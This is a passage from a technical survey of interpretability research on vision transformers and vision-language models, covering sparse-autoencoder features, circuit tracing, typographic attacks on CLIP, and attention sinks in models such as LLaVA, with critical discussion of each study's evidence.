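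Labelling tens of thousands of features by hand is impractical, so some researchers, such as Varma and colleagues, use a vision-language model to caption the patches that activate each feature most strongly. Other methods match the images against a list of concepts in CLIP's shared image-text space. These methods have the same limits as a logit lens that uses captions.

A fluent caption can also be too broad or too narrow. Han and colleagues describe a CLIP feature for a roaring face. Its activation map suggested an open mouth, but the feature also required eyes and a nose. A captioning model that saw only the most active patches would probably have labelled it "open mouth". One way to check a label is to test whether it predicts which new images will activate the feature. Giving the labelling model random sets of patches would also show how often it finds a theme where there is none.

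*From Activation to Intervention* (2026) interprets features with pictures instead of words. It shifts an image's patch tokens along a feature's direction, and a decoder turns the altered tokens back into an image so a person can see what changed. For a class-token feature, it first uses gradients to find the patch features that contribute to it, then shifts the patch tokens along a combination of their directions. This method needs no vocabulary, but the decoder may add details that the altered tokens don't contain.

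### Borrowing a language model's features

Language-model SAEs already have large public collections of labels. Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to reuse them through a method called VISTA. It starts with a frozen vision encoder and a frozen language model and trains only the linear projector between them. To the usual loss for predicting text, it adds the error that the language model's own SAEs make on the image tokens:

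$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{text} + \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{\ell\in M}\lVert \mathrm{SAE}_\ell(e^\ell)-e^\ell\rVert^2,$$

where $e^\ell$ is the state of the image tokens in layer $\ell$ of the language model, and $M$ is the set of layers where the penalty applies. The projector thus learns to produce tokens that features learned from text can describe.

Another language model judged whether the most active text features matched something in the image, and the match rate more than tripled. Scores on standard benchmarks generally dropped slightly with the small language model Gemma-2-2B, but improved on most of them with Llama-3.1-8B.

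Kravets and colleagues also checked whether the token that most activated a feature lay inside the box around the matching object. With Gemma-2-2B, it did 92.7% of the time for DINOv2, 70.2% for I-JEPA (which learns by predicting the representations of hidden regions) and 20.1% for CLIP. The CLIP figure is close to the 19.9% that TraceCLIP reported for final patch states matched directly with object names.

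Subtracting a feature's direction from selected tokens could make the language model stop mentioning an object, and adding another feature's direction could make it mention a different object instead. Removal worked 35% better and replacement 47% better than with the best method that used only the vision model's features. The text features therefore affect what the combined system outputs.

They are less direct evidence about the vision encoder, because VISTA never decomposes the encoder's own layers and trains the projector to make image tokens fit a vocabulary learned from text. A visual property with no counterpart in that vocabulary may be lost or labeled as the closest match.

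### Would a second training run find the same features?

Training starts from random weights, so two SAEs with the same data and settings can learn different dictionaries. Delisle and Tan counted a feature as shared if a second run had a feature with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. They measured a feature's importance by how much removing it harmed the model. In the five language models where the problem was worst, the runs shared 47% to 63% of all features but only 5% to 11% of the 50 most important ones.

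This happens because many combinations of features can rebuild the same dominant direction. To produce (10, 0), for example, an SAE can use the feature (1, 0) with an activation of 10. It can also use (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6) with activations of 6.25 each, because their second entries cancel. TopK allows either solution if both fit within its limit on the number of active features. A penalty on total activation favours the single feature, whose total is 10 instead of 12.5.

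Removing one feature from the pair leaves (5, −3.75). The unwanted −3.75 can do a lot of damage, so the feature looks important even though it is an accident of one training run. In GPT-2, adding a penalty to TopK increased the share of top features that recurred, from 6.4% to 94.9%, with almost no change in reconstruction. Removing the dominant direction before training also raised the share, to between 73% and 99.5% in the affected models.

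Two Gemma models whose main direction held 70% and 78% of the variance didn't have this problem. If DINOv2-giant's share is near 58%, its most important features may also be fairly stable. But even after the correction, only 44% to 68% of all dictionary features recurred in the language models. So a vision feature that appears in a single run is weak evidence that the model uses that concept, and it is sensible to train a second SAE before relying on it.

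### Do the features affect the output?

A feature can be active on every photograph of a zebra without helping the model recognise one. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) therefore treats the interpretation of each feature as a hypothesis and tests it by changing the feature.

Lim and colleagues replaced CLIP's layer-11 states with PatchSAE's reconstructions of them, which lowered ImageNet accuracy from 68.25% to 64.82%. Removing the features most often active for an image's class lowered accuracy much further, while removing the same number of random features made little difference. PatchSAE's class-related features therefore carry information that the last layer uses.

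Lim and colleagues applied the same SAE to MaPLe, a method that adapts CLIP to a new task by adding learned tokens. On a flower dataset, MaPLe raised accuracy from 56.3% to 88.1%, but the most active features for each class hardly changed. They concluded that adaptation mostly connects existing features to the right classes. But an SAE trained only on the original CLIP can't represent a feature that exists only in the adapted model, so the test was likely to miss new features.

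In the steering study, Joseph and colleagues set one feature at a time to a very high value on every patch and measured how CLIP's probabilities changed over 5,000 words:

$$S_f = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{I}|}\sum_{i\in\mathcal{I}}\sum_v\big(\tilde{P}_i(v)-P_i(v)\big)^2.$$

Here $P_i$ and $\tilde{P}_i$ are the probabilities for image $i$ before and after the change. If a feature shifts all the probability equally onto $n$ previously unlikely words, its score is about $1/n$. In layer 11, 1,322 of 12,000 features scored above 0.10, and about 100 shifted nearly all the probability onto one word, such as "dragon".

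A quarter of the features gave access to about 550 of the 5,000 words, while a quarter of the neurons gave access to about 50. But the SAE has 64 times as many features as the layer has neurons, so its advantage comes from having more features, and neurons did better per unit. The activations were also far above normal, so the experiment shows what a feature can do to the output, not what it usually does.

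Switching features off is closer to normal use. Joseph and colleagues removed features that were more active on images with writing added to mislead CLIP. Accuracy on three sets of such images rose from 66% to 72%, from 63% to 67% and from 54% to 79%, while ordinary ImageNet accuracy fell by 0.7 percentage points. On Waterbirds, removing background features raised accuracy on the worst group from 22.4% to only 24.6%, or to 36.6% when they allowed some loss on the other groups. Replacing whole attention heads with their averages had helped much more in a larger CLIP model, so intervening on smaller units doesn't always work better.

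Other experiments improved a model by altering its class token. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) raised CLIP's accuracy on three datasets by amplifying SAE features in the last layer. With Prisma, Joseph and colleagues found that replacing CLIP's final class token with an SAE's reconstruction of it lowered the loss from 6.762 to 6.758, perhaps because the SAE removes noise.

That improvement is hard to interpret. CLIP classifies most ImageNet images correctly, yet its original loss was close to 6.908, the loss from assigning equal probability to all 1,000 classes. The calculation probably left out CLIP's learned temperature, which makes its probabilities much sharper. The lower loss may therefore reflect a small change in the similarity scores, with no more images classified correctly.

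## Can circuits be traced as they are in language models?

Changing one feature or head can show that it affects the output, but not which other parts it works through. Circuit tracing is meant to recover those connections. The procedures developed for language models run on vision transformers with few changes, and some of the circuits are small and faithful. Choosing which images to compare and deciding what a circuit for "zebra" explains are harder.

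### Making a matched pair of images

Activation patching needs a clean input, a corrupted input that lacks the thing under study, and a metric $m$ for the behaviour. If a researcher puts some of the clean run's states into the corrupted run, those states recover the share

$$R = \frac{m_{\text{patched}}-m_{\text{corrupted}}}{m_{\text{clean}}-m_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

Suppose the logit for "zebra" is 9 on a photograph and 2 on the same photograph with the zebra removed. If patching one attention head's output from the original photograph into the second run raises the logit to 6, that head recovers 4/7 of the difference, or about 57%.

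Swapping one name in a sentence about Mary and John changes a token or two and leaves the rest in place, so every token in one run has a counterpart in the other. Photographs of a horse and a zebra don't line up this well. The horse covers different patches and stands in front of a different background, so activation patching transfers all of these differences at once. The corruption also has to cover the whole object, because if a zebra fills 60 patches, hiding one leaves stripes in the other 59. It has to be applied to the pixels, before attention can copy information about the zebra into the background patches.

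| Corruption | What happens to the object | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Strong noise hides it, but weak noise may leave the outline visible | Adds a texture that can activate features of its own |
| Masking with a plain colour | Removes colour and texture, but a mask cut to the outline keeps the shape | Adds a sharp edge and a flat area unlike a normal photograph |
| Inpainting | Replaces it with plausible background | Depends on an accurate outline and on what the filling model invents |

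Inpainting is the closest image equivalent to swapping a word in a sentence, because the background patches keep the same pixels in the same positions. Żukowska and colleagues used it for this reason. They took their image pairs from a collection of ImageNet photographs with the objects already cut out and filled in.

Researchers can also skip the corrupted image and alter internal states directly. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* sets features to their median values, and *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* adds random noise to their outputs. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, set units to zero. The choice can matter a great deal. In the experiments on registers, zeros ruined accuracy, while averages barely changed it. None of these studies tests the options on the same circuit, so their scores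 aren't directly comparable.

A less obvious drawback of inpainting is that it can't show how much the model relies on the background. The background is the same in both runs, so patching a connection that carries only background information makes no difference, and the search discards that connection. This keeps the circuit focused on the object. But the discarded connections still carry the background to the rest of the model during testing, so some of a zebra circuit's accuracy may come from the savannah.

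### Pruning connections one at a time

Żukowska and colleagues' method, Visual Circuit Discovery (Vi-CD), adapts an algorithm from language models that treats the model as a graph. The nodes are the input, the attention heads, the MLPs and the output, and an edge runs from each node to every later node that receives its output.

ViT-Base has 11,611 edges between components if each head has its own input node. Vi-CD gives the 12 heads in a layer one shared input node, which reduces the total to 2,041. Of these, 157 lead to the output, one from each term in the residual-stream sum. Because the heads share a node, an edge into layer 6's attention doesn't show which of the layer's heads use the information. Each edge also covers all tokens at once, so the circuit doesn't show where in the image the information came from.

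Let $r_u(x)$ be what node $u$ writes on the clean image $x$ and $r_u(\tilde x)$ what it writes on the corrupted one. Node $v$ then receives

$$\mathrm{in}_v = \sum_u \big[i_{uv}\,r_u(x) + (1-i_{uv})\,r_u(\tilde x)\big],$$

where $i_{uv}$ is 1 if the edge is in the circuit and 0 if it isn't. Vi-CD starts with every edge in the circuit and switches one to its corrupted value. If the target class's logit changes by less than a threshold, the edge stays out, and the search moves on to the next edge with the smaller circuit. Each search uses 128 images of one class that the model classifies correctly.

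On a supervised ViT-B, the resulting circuits classified images of their own class almost perfectly with about 200 edges, fewer than 10% of the total. The best competing method, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), needed about ten times as many for similar accuracy. EAP-IG, which also comes from language-model research, estimates the effects of all edges at once by averaging gradients over several points between the corrupted and clean inputs. A version without the averaging did little better than removing edges at random.

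Testing edges individually takes far more compute, so a good gradient method would still be valuable. The comparison may also slightly understate how well gradient methods can perform. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* found that ordinary gradients are unreliable in vision transformers and that correcting them helps a great deal, but Żukowska and colleagues didn't test EAP-IG with corrected gradients.

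### Switching a circuit off

Wrong words written on photographs can mislead CLIP, which gives researchers an unusually well-matched pair of images to compare. Żukowska and colleagues used the photograph with writing as the "clean" input, because the writing produces the behaviour under study, and the same photograph without writing as the corrupted one. They searched for circuits for 13 words that often fooled OpenCLIP.

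They then averaged the difference between the two runs to get a direction $v$ for each component and patch position. During a new run, they removed part of the component's output $h$ along that direction:

$$h' = h-\alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\frac{h\cdot v}{\lVert v\rVert^2}\right)v.$$

The ReLU limits the change to outputs that point towards the writing. Each cell below gives the result before and after this intervention.

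| Writing added | Attack success | Accuracy with writing | Accuracy without writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large word | 39.1% / 2.8% | 34.7% / 50.0% | 57.0% / 55.8% |
| Many small words | 39.4% / 1.6% | 34.7% / 49.1% | 57.1% / 55.7% |
| Words along the border | 39.5% / 3.1% | 34.4% / 45.0% | 57.1% / 49.9% |

The researchers chose the strength $\alpha$ to cut attack success by 90%, so the large drop in the first column partly reflects that choice. The small loss of ordinary accuracy is more informative, though the loss was larger with writing along the border. When they intervened on an equal number of random edges, attack success fell much less, with a similar loss of accuracy. Intervening only in early layers also worked, so CLIP seems to send information about the writing through identifiable connections early on.

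A second test gave weaker evidence. CLIP matched captions with added words about weapons to harmless pictures 11.7% of the time. Intervening on circuits for three weapon classes lowered this to about 5%, but intervening on random edges lowered it to about 9%. Roughly two fifths of the improvement could therefore come from disturbing any set of edges of that size.

### Circuits made of features

A circuit of heads and MLPs shows where information travels but not what it means. The residual replacement model uses SAE features as nodes instead. It describes each layer's residual stream as a set of features plus an error term, then connects features in neighbouring layers. For features $u$ and $d$, the importance of the connection is

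$$I(u\to d) = \frac{\partial m}{\partial d}\,\frac{\partial d}{\partial u}\,(u-u'),$$

where $u'$ is the median activation of $u$ and $m$ is the target class's logit minus the average logit. The formula estimates how much $u$ affects the prediction through $d$. The search picks the most important features in the last layer, then the features in the layer before that contribute most to those, and continues back to the first layer.

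Ordinary gradients can fail here, for example at layer normalisation. Doubling a token's vector doesn't change the normalised result, so the gradient along that vector is zero. Multiplying the gradient by the vector then gives a total contribution of zero, even though the result depends entirely on the vector. The LibraGrad method removes or rescales such paths when computing gradients, and *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* extends it to SAE features.

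The study measured faithfulness with the recovery formula above. For the corrupted run, it set every feature to its median. The table gives scores averaged over many circuit sizes for 1,500 ImageNet images.

| Method | Supervised ViT | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random features | 30.2% | 27.5% | 27.0% |
| Features chosen by their total effect | 64.9% | 58.9% | 50.7% |
| Features chosen by their connections | 74.2% | 64.1% | 52.2% |
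| The same, with corrected gradients | 94.1% | 85.1% | 82.3% |
| Neurons, with both improvements | 61.4% | 42.8% | 32.4% |

Correcting the gradients made the largest difference, especially for CLIP. SAE features also did much better than neurons at every step, so SAEs do more than make the circuits easier to label. But the circuits in the study's diagrams keep only three features per layer, and faithfulness averaged over circuit sizes doesn't show how faithful such small circuits are.

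One diagram traces how ViT-B/16 recognises a Granny Smith apple. The main features in layers 0 to 5 respond to green. Features for round shapes appear by layer 6 and narrow to round fruit by layer 8. In layer 9, a feature active only for Granny Smith apples combines colour and shape, and it dominates the prediction in the last layer.

The sequence is plausible, but some of its arrows may not represent any computation. Many strongly connected features point in similar directions, as they would if the residual stream just carried "green" forward from one layer to the next. The change from round fruit to Granny Smith is more interesting, but the circuit skips over the attention heads and MLPs, so it doesn't show which of them made the change. Showing the model a red apple and a green ball would test whether it needs both colour and shape.

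The researchers did test another circuit by intervening. In a picture of a freight car, features for graffiti, a container and wheels all fed the "freight car" feature. They switched off the graffiti feature, along with one misleading feature in each of six other classes. The model became better at telling images with only the misleading cue from images of the real object, and its average area under the curve rose from 0.854 to 0.904. Overall accuracy fell by only 0.1 percentage points. A method that searches each class's whole training set scored 0.917, so finding the feature from a single image per class worked nearly as well. But earlier work had already identified these seven classes as having misleading cues, which made the features easier to find.

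### What averaging over tokens hides

The residual replacement model keeps its circuits small by combining all tokens. If $u_i$ is feature $u$ on token $i$, the importance of a connection is a sum over every pair of tokens:

$$I(u\to d)=\sum_i\sum_j I(u_i\to d_j).$$

With 197 tokens, one number replaces 38,809. Positive and negative terms can also cancel. Suppose "green" on the apple adds 3 to the evidence for Granny Smith, while "green" on the lawn subtracts 3. The total is zero, so the search may drop the feature even though it matters in both places.

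The sum also can't show whether two features belong to the same object. An image of a green apple and an image of a red ball on a green lawn could both give a circuit containing "green" and "round". To tell them apart, a researcher would need to know whether the two features were active on the same patches and whether attention combined them. The sum also hides the route from the patches to the class token, which is the only token the classifier uses. As a compromise, researchers could group tokens into the object, the background and the class token, which would leave nine pairs of groups instead of 38,809 pairs of tokens.

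### Tracing abstract concepts

*Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* applies transcoder circuits to icons for abstract concepts such as "angry", which an icon might show with fire and a frowning face. The researchers suspected that CLIP uses concrete things like these as intermediate steps to the abstract concept. They trained a transcoder for each MLP in CLIP's ViT-B/32 and in DINOv2, and again averaged over patches. Replacing all 12 of CLIP's MLPs with transcoders lowered its accuracy on the icons only from 74.3% to 72.9%, so the transcoders approximated the MLPs closely.

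To find the important features, they gave the target concept a credit of one and passed it backwards. If $A_{s\to t}$ is the contribution of feature $s$ to feature $t$, the credit of $s$ is

$$\mathrm{MF}(s)=\sum_t \frac{A_{s\to t}}{\sum_{s'}A_{s'\to t}}\,\mathrm{MF}(t).$$

If a fire feature adds 3 to "angry" and a face feature adds 1, they receive 75% and 25% of the credit. The calculation leaves out negative contributions, so it can't find evidence against a concept.

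Early and middle layers received most of the credit, and most of their features were for colours and shapes. The share of features for objects, text and abstract ideas grew with depth. When an icon contained the written word, many of CLIP's paths went from shape features to text features. These paths were much weaker in DINOv2, which learned without captions. DINOv2 also has no score for "angry", so the researchers had to build a target, for instance by averaging its vectors for icons of the same concept.

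The names of the features are less certain than the paths. The researchers could label a feature only with things that a language model had listed as present in the icon, so a feature on a path to "angry" was likely to get a name like "fire" if the icon showed fire. In an audit of the links, people judged 74.6% to have a specific relation to the target concept, compared with 22.9% of mismatched links. This tests whether the names make sense together more than whether they describe the features correctly.

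Adding noise to features that accounted for half of the credit could lower the probability of the correct concept about sevenfold. Adding it to an equal number of random features outside the circuit had almost no effect. But about 95% of features are inactive on any given image, which makes this contrast less impressive. A fairer control would use active features from outside the circuit.

The circuits also did no better than random ones of the same size when every other feature was disrupted. Restoring the most active 3% of the outside features recovered 50% of the original score, and restoring 4% recovered 98%. CLIP's transcoders have 589,824 features, so 4% is about 23,600, or roughly four fifths of those active on a typical image. The researchers describe this as a small addition, though the average circuit has only 162 features. With a random circuit in place of the real one, even restoring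 all the outside features didn't help. The traced features therefore seem necessary, but they are far from a complete explanation.

### Would other images give the same circuit?

A circuit may depend on the images used to find it. Żukowska and colleagues repeated their search 20 times for each class, with different sets of 128 images. For pairs of circuits, they divided the number of shared edges by the number in at least one of the two, and got values of 0.6 to 0.8. Two 200-edge circuits with a value of 0.6 share 150 edges. Using more images made the circuits more alike, and edges from attention heads varied most.

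The researchers attribute the variation to redundancy. If two heads supply the same evidence, the search can remove either one and keep the other, and a small difference between image sets can determine which one it keeps. Removing a head then changes the test for every later edge. A single circuit is therefore one of several that would perform the task, and the model may still use edges that the circuit leaves out.

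Anani and colleagues keep only the parts that survive changes to the dataset. Starting with 50 images of a class, their method deletes each image with probability $p$, runs an existing circuit search on the rest, and repeats this 1,000 times. A unit enters the certified circuit if it almost always appears, with a required frequency $\tau$. The method certifies units that almost never appear as outside the circuit, and makes no decision about the rest. With 99.9% confidence, the certified decisions stay the same after any

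$$r = \left\lfloor\frac{\ln(1.5-\tau)}{\ln p}\right\rfloor$$

additions, deletions or replacements of images. The main vision experiments used $\tau=0.95$ and $p=0.6$. The fraction is then 1.17, so the guarantee covers a change to one image. Covering 59 changes requires $p=0.99$, which would leave an average of half an image from a set of 50. Larger guarantees therefore need much larger datasets, and with 1,000 images per class the method could cover 59 changes without losing accuracy.

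The largest improvements were on a convolutional network, ResNet-101. On ViT-B/16, where the units were the MLPs' output channels, the accuracy of certified circuits at their best size was within about two percentage points of that of ordinary ones. The guarantee also covers only stability, so a search that ignored the images and always returned the same arbitrary circuit would meet it perfectly without the circuit being correct.

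The method can in principle work with any circuit search, including Vi-CD, but with Vi-CD it would probably take a lot of computation. Anani and colleagues computed a score for each image once and reused it, so 1,000 repetitions took only 2.4 times as long as a single search. Vi-CD tests each edge in a circuit that earlier decisions have changed, so each repetition would have to redo most of the work.

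### A mechanism or a label?

Anani and colleagues' accuracy scores show a problem with class circuits in general, which is that they can score higher than the model they come from. On ImageNet, ResNet-101 classified 78% of the test images correctly, while its certified circuits scored 95%. On a set of unusually hard photographs, the full model scored 7% and the circuits 94%. They take this as evidence that the circuits leave out misleading features and capture the concept better.

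But they tested each circuit only on images of its own class, so a "crocodile" circuit that labelled every image "crocodile" would score 100%. This is a serious concern because of the results on ImageNet-O, a set of images of objects that belong to none of the 1,000 classes. The circuits gave the expected class for 98% of these images, compared with 81% for the full model, even though that answer is wrong. Removing units may have made the circuits more biased towards their class rather than better at recognising it. Also, a circuit that scores 94% where the full model scores 7% isn't a faithful account of the model.

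Vi-CD's main test has the same weakness, since it also measures accuracy only on the target class. Żukowska and colleagues also combined the circuits of two classes and found that the combined circuit could tell the classes apart. This is better evidence, but the ten classes they used, including a church, a golf ball and a fish, are easy to distinguish. A harder test would run the zebra circuit on horses and check whether it gives the same answers as the full model, including the same mistakes.

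Related classes have more similar circuits. In OpenCLIP, the circuits for two breeds of corgi overlapped much more than those for a corgi and a revolver. The model may process the two dogs in the same way, but some of the overlap near the output may come from the labels, because the classifier compares images with caption vectors and the captions for two corgis are similar.

The deeper difficulty is that an image class doesn't specify a procedure. The sentence about Mary and John can be completed by finding the name that appears only once, so a researcher can check whether a circuit does this. There is no such rule for "zebra", since the model might recognise one zebra by its stripes and another by its head, and a circuit averaged over both may not describe either. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* found that circuits for images of the same class became more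 alike in later layers, which suggests that different early computations can lead to the same label.

Tasks that vary one thing at a time come closer to the language experiments. Adding writing to a photograph isolates the effect of the text, and the same-or-different task with simple coloured shapes has a rule that a researcher can check. These tasks cover only a small part of what a vision transformer does, but an experiment can show that a proposed circuit for one of them is wrong.

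## What changes when a vision encoder feeds a language model?

The circuits in the previous section end at a class score or a match with a caption. In a vision-language model, the encoder's patch tokens instead pass through a small connecting network into a language model, which generates the answer. A correct finding about the encoder can therefore explain little of what the full system outputs.

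### From patches to words in LLaVA-1.5

LLaVA-1.5-7B is one of the most studied open models of this kind. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki (2026), in *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models*, describe it as a frozen CLIP encoder, an MLP that maps image features into the language model's space, and the language model itself. The encoder, CLIP's ViT-L/14, splits each 336-pixel image into a 24-by-24 grid of 576 patches. LLaVA takes the patch tokens from the encoder's second-to-last layer and drops the class token. This CLIP model has no registers, but systems whose encoders have them normally drop the registers too.

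LLaVA reads patch states from CLIP's second-to-last layer, which makes sense because CLIP's loss doesn't train the final patch states. The earlier states do affect the loss, but they don't have to line up with caption words. LLaVA trains a new connector, which can pick up information along directions that don't match those words.

If $v_i$ is the encoder's state for patch $i$, the connector computes

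$$p_i = W_2\,\mathrm{GELU}(W_1 v_i),$$

leaving out the biases, where GELU is a smooth relative of the ReLU. The vector grows from 1,024 entries to 4,096, the width of the language model. The connector treats each patch separately, so image token $i$ still belongs to patch $i$. The language model then receives one sequence: a short system text, the 576 image tokens row by row, and the question. A patch's right-hand neighbour is one position away and the patch below it is 24 positions away.

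The language model applies a causal mask to the image tokens. Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) point out in *Encoded but Unused* that most current models place image tokens before the question, so the mask stops the image tokens from attending to it. A patch showing a car has the same state whether the question is about the car's colour or the weather, and the question's tokens have to attend to the image tokens to get information about the image. This makes experiments easier, because changing the question doesn't change any image token. Each image token can still carry information from other patches, though, because the encoder has already mixed information between them in both directions.

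The training loss covers only text, so the language model's last-layer changes to the image tokens don't affect the answer. The final states of those tokens go untrained for the same reason as CLIP's final patches.

### Sinks from the encoder and sinks from the language model

Artifact tokens are patch tokens, so dropping the class token doesn't remove them. *To Sink or Not to Sink* (Luo, Fan and colleagues, 2025) traced them through LLaVA-1.5-7B. Most patch tokens left the encoder with a norm below 60, but three to five per image had norms above 100. The language model gave these high-norm tokens about seven times as much attention as the others while generating its answer. This wasn't inevitable, because the connector could have learned to reduce their norms.

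Other image tokens become sinks only inside the language model. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *See What You Are Told*, noticed that LLaVA's attention maps had bright spots in the same places whichever word they examined. The tokens at those spots had huge values in entries 1415 and 2533, the same two entries that are huge in the start token of LLaMA-2, the language model underneath. The test for such a token is

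$$\phi(x)=\max_{d\in\{1415,\,2533\}}\frac{|x_d|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{D}\sum_k x_k^2}} \ge 20,$$

where $D$ is 4,096. At the threshold, a single entry accounts for $20^2/4096$, or about 10%, of the token's squared length.

The sinks inherited from the encoder had large values in entries 982, 2494 and 3263, rather than in the entries that mark the language model's own sinks, so a search based on the language model's entries can miss them. On average, each inherited sink received 1.13% of the attention, compared with 1.27% for each sink formed in the language model and 0.15% for each ordinary image token.

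Whether sinks of the second kind appear seems to depend heavily on the language model. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (Zhang, Martin and colleagues, 2026) examined ten models. It counted an image token as a sink if the token lay outside the object in question and received at least 100 times the attention it would get if attention to the image were spread evenly. InternVL3-8B and InternVL3.5-8B share a vision encoder but use different language models, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. Sinks received 2% of the image attention in InternVL3-8B and 24% in InternVL3.5-8B. The two systems also differ in training, so the language model may not explain the whole difference. The threshold is also far stricter than the averages above, so it could miss most of the inherited sinks in LLaVA.

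These strong sinks can be identified by the direction of their keys. Every language model in the study already has a text token that acts as a sink. After subtracting the average image key, the researchers found that the image sinks' keys pointed almost the same way as that token's key. Copying the text sink's key to eight random image tokens gave them 91% to 97% of the image attention, while a random key of the same length gave them at most 9%. Token norms, the usual sign of an artifact token, identified sinks in some model families but not in others.

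### Removing sinks, and using them

Kang and colleagues blocked attention from text to the sinks they had found, and LLaVA's scores barely changed. Blocking the same number of random image tokens did much more harm. They then moved 60% of the attention on sinks to the other image tokens, in heads that already attended mostly to meaningful parts of the image. This raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on GQA, a set of questions about photographs, from 62.0% to 63.5%. When they did this in every head, the model stopped producing usable answers.

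Moving attention from sinks to ordinary image tokens, in proportion to their existing weights, makes a head draw more on the image as a whole but doesn't change how those tokens rank against each other. The gain therefore doesn't show that the model had been attending to the wrong objects. Suppose a head gives 0.5 of its attention to sinks, 0.3 to ordinary image tokens and 0.2 to text. Moving 60% of the sinks' share adds 0.3 to the ordinary image tokens, so each one's weight doubles.

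Zhang and colleagues changed only the sinks' keys, setting each key's component along the text sink's direction to the median for the image. They tested this on V*, a benchmark of questions about small objects in large photographs.

| Model | Image attention held by sinks | Most-attended patch lies on the object, before / after | Accuracy, before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 66% | 0% / 47% | 73% / 73% |
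| Pixtral-12B | 76% | 0% / 16% | 50% / 50% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 24% | 0% / 72% | 71% / 68% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 63% | 1% / 0% | 68% / 65% |

In the first three models, the freed attention went back to the text sink, not to the object. The object became the brightest patch only because the patches that had been brighter lost attention. The sinks received a lot of attention, but their value vectors were small, so they supplied only 3% to 16% of the attention output's norm and behave like no-operation sinks.

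In most of Gemma-4's layers, by contrast, a token can attend only to a window of recent tokens, and the question is too far from the text sink to attend to it. Image tokens act as sinks in those layers instead. Their values are of ordinary size, and editing their keys changed the model's output noticeably without cleaning up the map. Shrinking the image until the whole prompt fitted in the window moved a third to a half of the question's attention in those layers back to the text.

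A cleaner map can still be useful to other software. The researchers ran each model a second time on an enlarged crop of the region with the most attention. For Qwen3-VL-8B on V*, the crop missed the object in 78% of cases with the raw map and 10% with the cleaned one. Across 28 pairs of model and benchmark, the second pass raised accuracy by 2.9 points with crops from raw maps and 4.1 points with crops from cleaned maps.

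If removing sinks leaves the answers alone, it is surprising that Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sink Token*, improved accuracy by shrinking the sink direction. The difference is that they edited every key, not just those of the sinks. Let $u$ be the direction of the sink's key, $q$ a query, $c$ the attention scaling factor and $\beta$ the fraction removed. The balance between two tokens $i$ and $j$ then shifts by

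$$\Delta\log\frac{a_j}{a_i} = -\beta\,c\,(q\cdot u)\,\big((k_j-k_i)\cdot u\big).$$

With $c\,(q\cdot u)=1$ and $\beta=0.4$, the attention weight of a token whose key has a component of 2 along $u$ falls by 45% relative to that of a token with a component of 0.5. Editing only the sink's key changes the softmax total, but that total cancels out of the ratio between the two weights, so the ratio stays the same.

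Average accuracy on nine benchmarks rose from 49.9% to 55.0% for LLaVA-OneVision-7B and from 60.4% to 63.1% for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, but by less than one point for two other models. Some of LLaVA-OneVision's gain may have come from clearer answers rather than better vision, because the scoring counted unfinished or ambiguous responses as wrong and the model started at only 61.2% on POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions.

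Luo and colleagues tried using the inherited sinks instead of removing them. They collected 600 questions and had GPT-4o rate how complex each image was and how much of it the question concerned. Giving the language model only the encoder's sinks worked well for broad questions about simple images. Leaving the sinks out improved the results for questions about details in busy images. This fits the earlier probe results on artifact tokens. Some of the broad questions may need hardly any visual input, so testing with four random patches would be a useful comparison.

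Moving the sinks to the front of the image tokens lets all later image tokens attend to them under the causal mask, but this changed average scores on a set of general benchmarks by only 0.02 to 0.42 points in four models. Using separate connectors for sinks and other patches, along with a module that weights the two groups, raised a small model's average from 48.6 to 54.3, but LLaVA-7B's only from 56.55 to 56.59.

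These results are compatible with the masking experiment because Kang and colleagues selected sinks by the language model's own entries. That method would have left most inherited sinks in place, and moving attention to "ordinary" image tokens would have strengthened those sinks. There is little sign, though, that a full-sized model needs artifact tokens. Adding a test-time register to another LLaVA model's encoder left the model's average score unchanged. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* reports that the register also made the attention from answer to image easier to interpret.

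Attention sinks also vary with depth. In examples from *SAGE* (2026), early and final layers attended to nearly the same regions whatever the prompt, while attention in the middle layers depended on the question. Averaging attention over all layers can hide this dependence.

### Three ways to put an image token into words

A language model has a vocabulary, which a vision encoder alone lacks, so researchers can check which words an image token resembles. The simplest method finds the closest input embeddings, the vectors that represent words before the first layer. The logit lens applies the model's output layer to the token. *LatentLens* compares the token with the states of words in real sentences. It ran almost three million image captions through the language model and stored the states of their words at eight layers. For example, the closest match for a patch showing part of a tower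 might be the word "clocks" in a caption about a stone tower with gold clocks.

They tested 15 models. Nine paired each of three language models (OLMo-7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2-7B) with each of three encoders (CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2), and for these they trained only the connector. The other six were existing systems. They used GPT-5 to judge whether at least one of the five closest words fitted the image.

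| Method | Interpretable tokens, all 15 models | Pattern across layers in the nine trained combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest input embedding | 32% | 34–62% with OLMo, 20–50% with Llama 3, under 20% with Qwen2 |
| Logit lens | 24% | Under 25% in early layers, rising to 60–80% in late layers with OLMo |
| LatentLens | 68% | Mostly 60–85% in every layer, falling to about 53% at the end for some OLMo models |

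The methods disagree partly because image tokens don't resemble input word embeddings when they enter the language model. Even at the input, they were closest to representations of caption words from the middle of the network, typically layers 8 to 16. The connector seems to produce vectors that already carry meaning in context. If so, input embeddings are the wrong reference, and so is the output layer until late in the network.

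The logit lens can return words that might follow a patch's content instead of describing it, because it uses the output layer, which predicts the next word. For a patch showing the printed word "couch", LatentLens returned "couch", while the logit lens returned possible continuations such as "es" or "potato". The logit lens is also less reliable in late layers, because no loss trains the final states of image tokens.

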